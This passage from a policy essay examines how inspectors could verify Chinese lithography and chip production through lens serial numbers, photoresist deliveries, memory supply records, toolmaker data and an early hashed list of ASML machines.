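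Lenses could provide a different kind of evidence. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that Yuliangsheng reportedly uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The Financial Times' sources suggested that the lenses may have come from the second-hand market. If inspectors could read a lens's serial number, Zeiss and ASML might be able to identify the machine it came from. Inspectors would then learn how the Chinese machine was built and that an ASML machine had probably lost its lens.

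Photoresist records may remain useful for even longer, because every lithography machine needs resist, whoever built it. AI Futures Project puts Chinese producers' share of the resists for DUV machines below 1 per cent. Inspectors would learn little from a national total, though. In the example, 25 Chinese machines do the work of 12 or 13 ASML ones, so they would add less than 4 per cent to the resist that 350 ASML machines use. Inspectors would learn far more from deliveries to individual plants. If a plant regularly ordered immersion resist but had no immersion machine in ASML's or Nikon's files, they would have a good reason to visit. A secret plant could avoid this by using Chinese resist and accepting more faulty chips. One Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times gives yields of around 60 per cent for a domestic resist, against about 95 per cent for one from Shin-Etsu.

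Records from foreign memory makers may not stay useful for much longer than lithography records. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory makers, and China's logic chip production three to five years behind TSMC. Chinese accelerators could stop needing Korean memory at about the same time as their processors stop needing ASML's machines.

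Eventually, inspectors would need records from Chinese toolmakers. SMEE evidently collects them, since it says its machines are available more than 92 per cent of the time, which it could not calculate without data from its customers' plants. Aishengna is harder to judge because it has no website and has published nothing about its operations. If China agreed to report each new machine's serial number and address, inspectors could compare the number of machines reported with Japanese parts deliveries while those deliveries continued. After that, they would have to rely on visits to the toolmakers' factories, where they could count the machines before they were shipped.

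### Would an early list keep its value?

Public figures for the lithography machines already in China are hard to reconcile. AI Futures Project says China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, while Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone. TrendForce cites a count of 95 DUV imports in 2025. Some of these totals may include dry machines while others don't. ASML's files could settle the count, and the company can reconstruct sales from years ago. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, used toolmakers' sales data to trace how their business with Chinese state-owned companies grew from 2022 to 2024.

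A full list would be easiest to make while Chinese immersion machines are so few. If China declared its five to 12 machines at the same time, inspectors could visit every one. By 2030 there might be a hundred or more, and a machine left off the first declaration would be much harder to find among them.

The addresses would go out of date faster than the serial numbers. If 5 per cent of 350 machines moved each year without ASML's knowledge, about 270 would still be at their original address after five years and 210 after ten. But inspectors would still know how many machines to look for, and could ask China to show them the other 80 or 140. UNSCOM's list of Iraq's imported Scuds remained useful for the same reason long after the missiles were delivered.

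The list would become a less reliable guide to production over time, because owners can upgrade their machines, and it could never limit how many machines China builds. But it would remain useful for telling old foreign machines from new Chinese ones. Without it, a government could claim that an undeclared immersion machine was an old import that somebody had forgotten to register.

ASML could prepare such a list before any inspectorate exists, and without revealing its customers. It could record each machine's serial number, owner, address, main components and date of last service, then give the Dutch government a cryptographic digest of the file. If an agreement came years later, inspectors could use the digest to check that the file hadn't been changed. ASML would need to do this before a servicing ban took effect, while its engineers could still check any entries they were unsure of.
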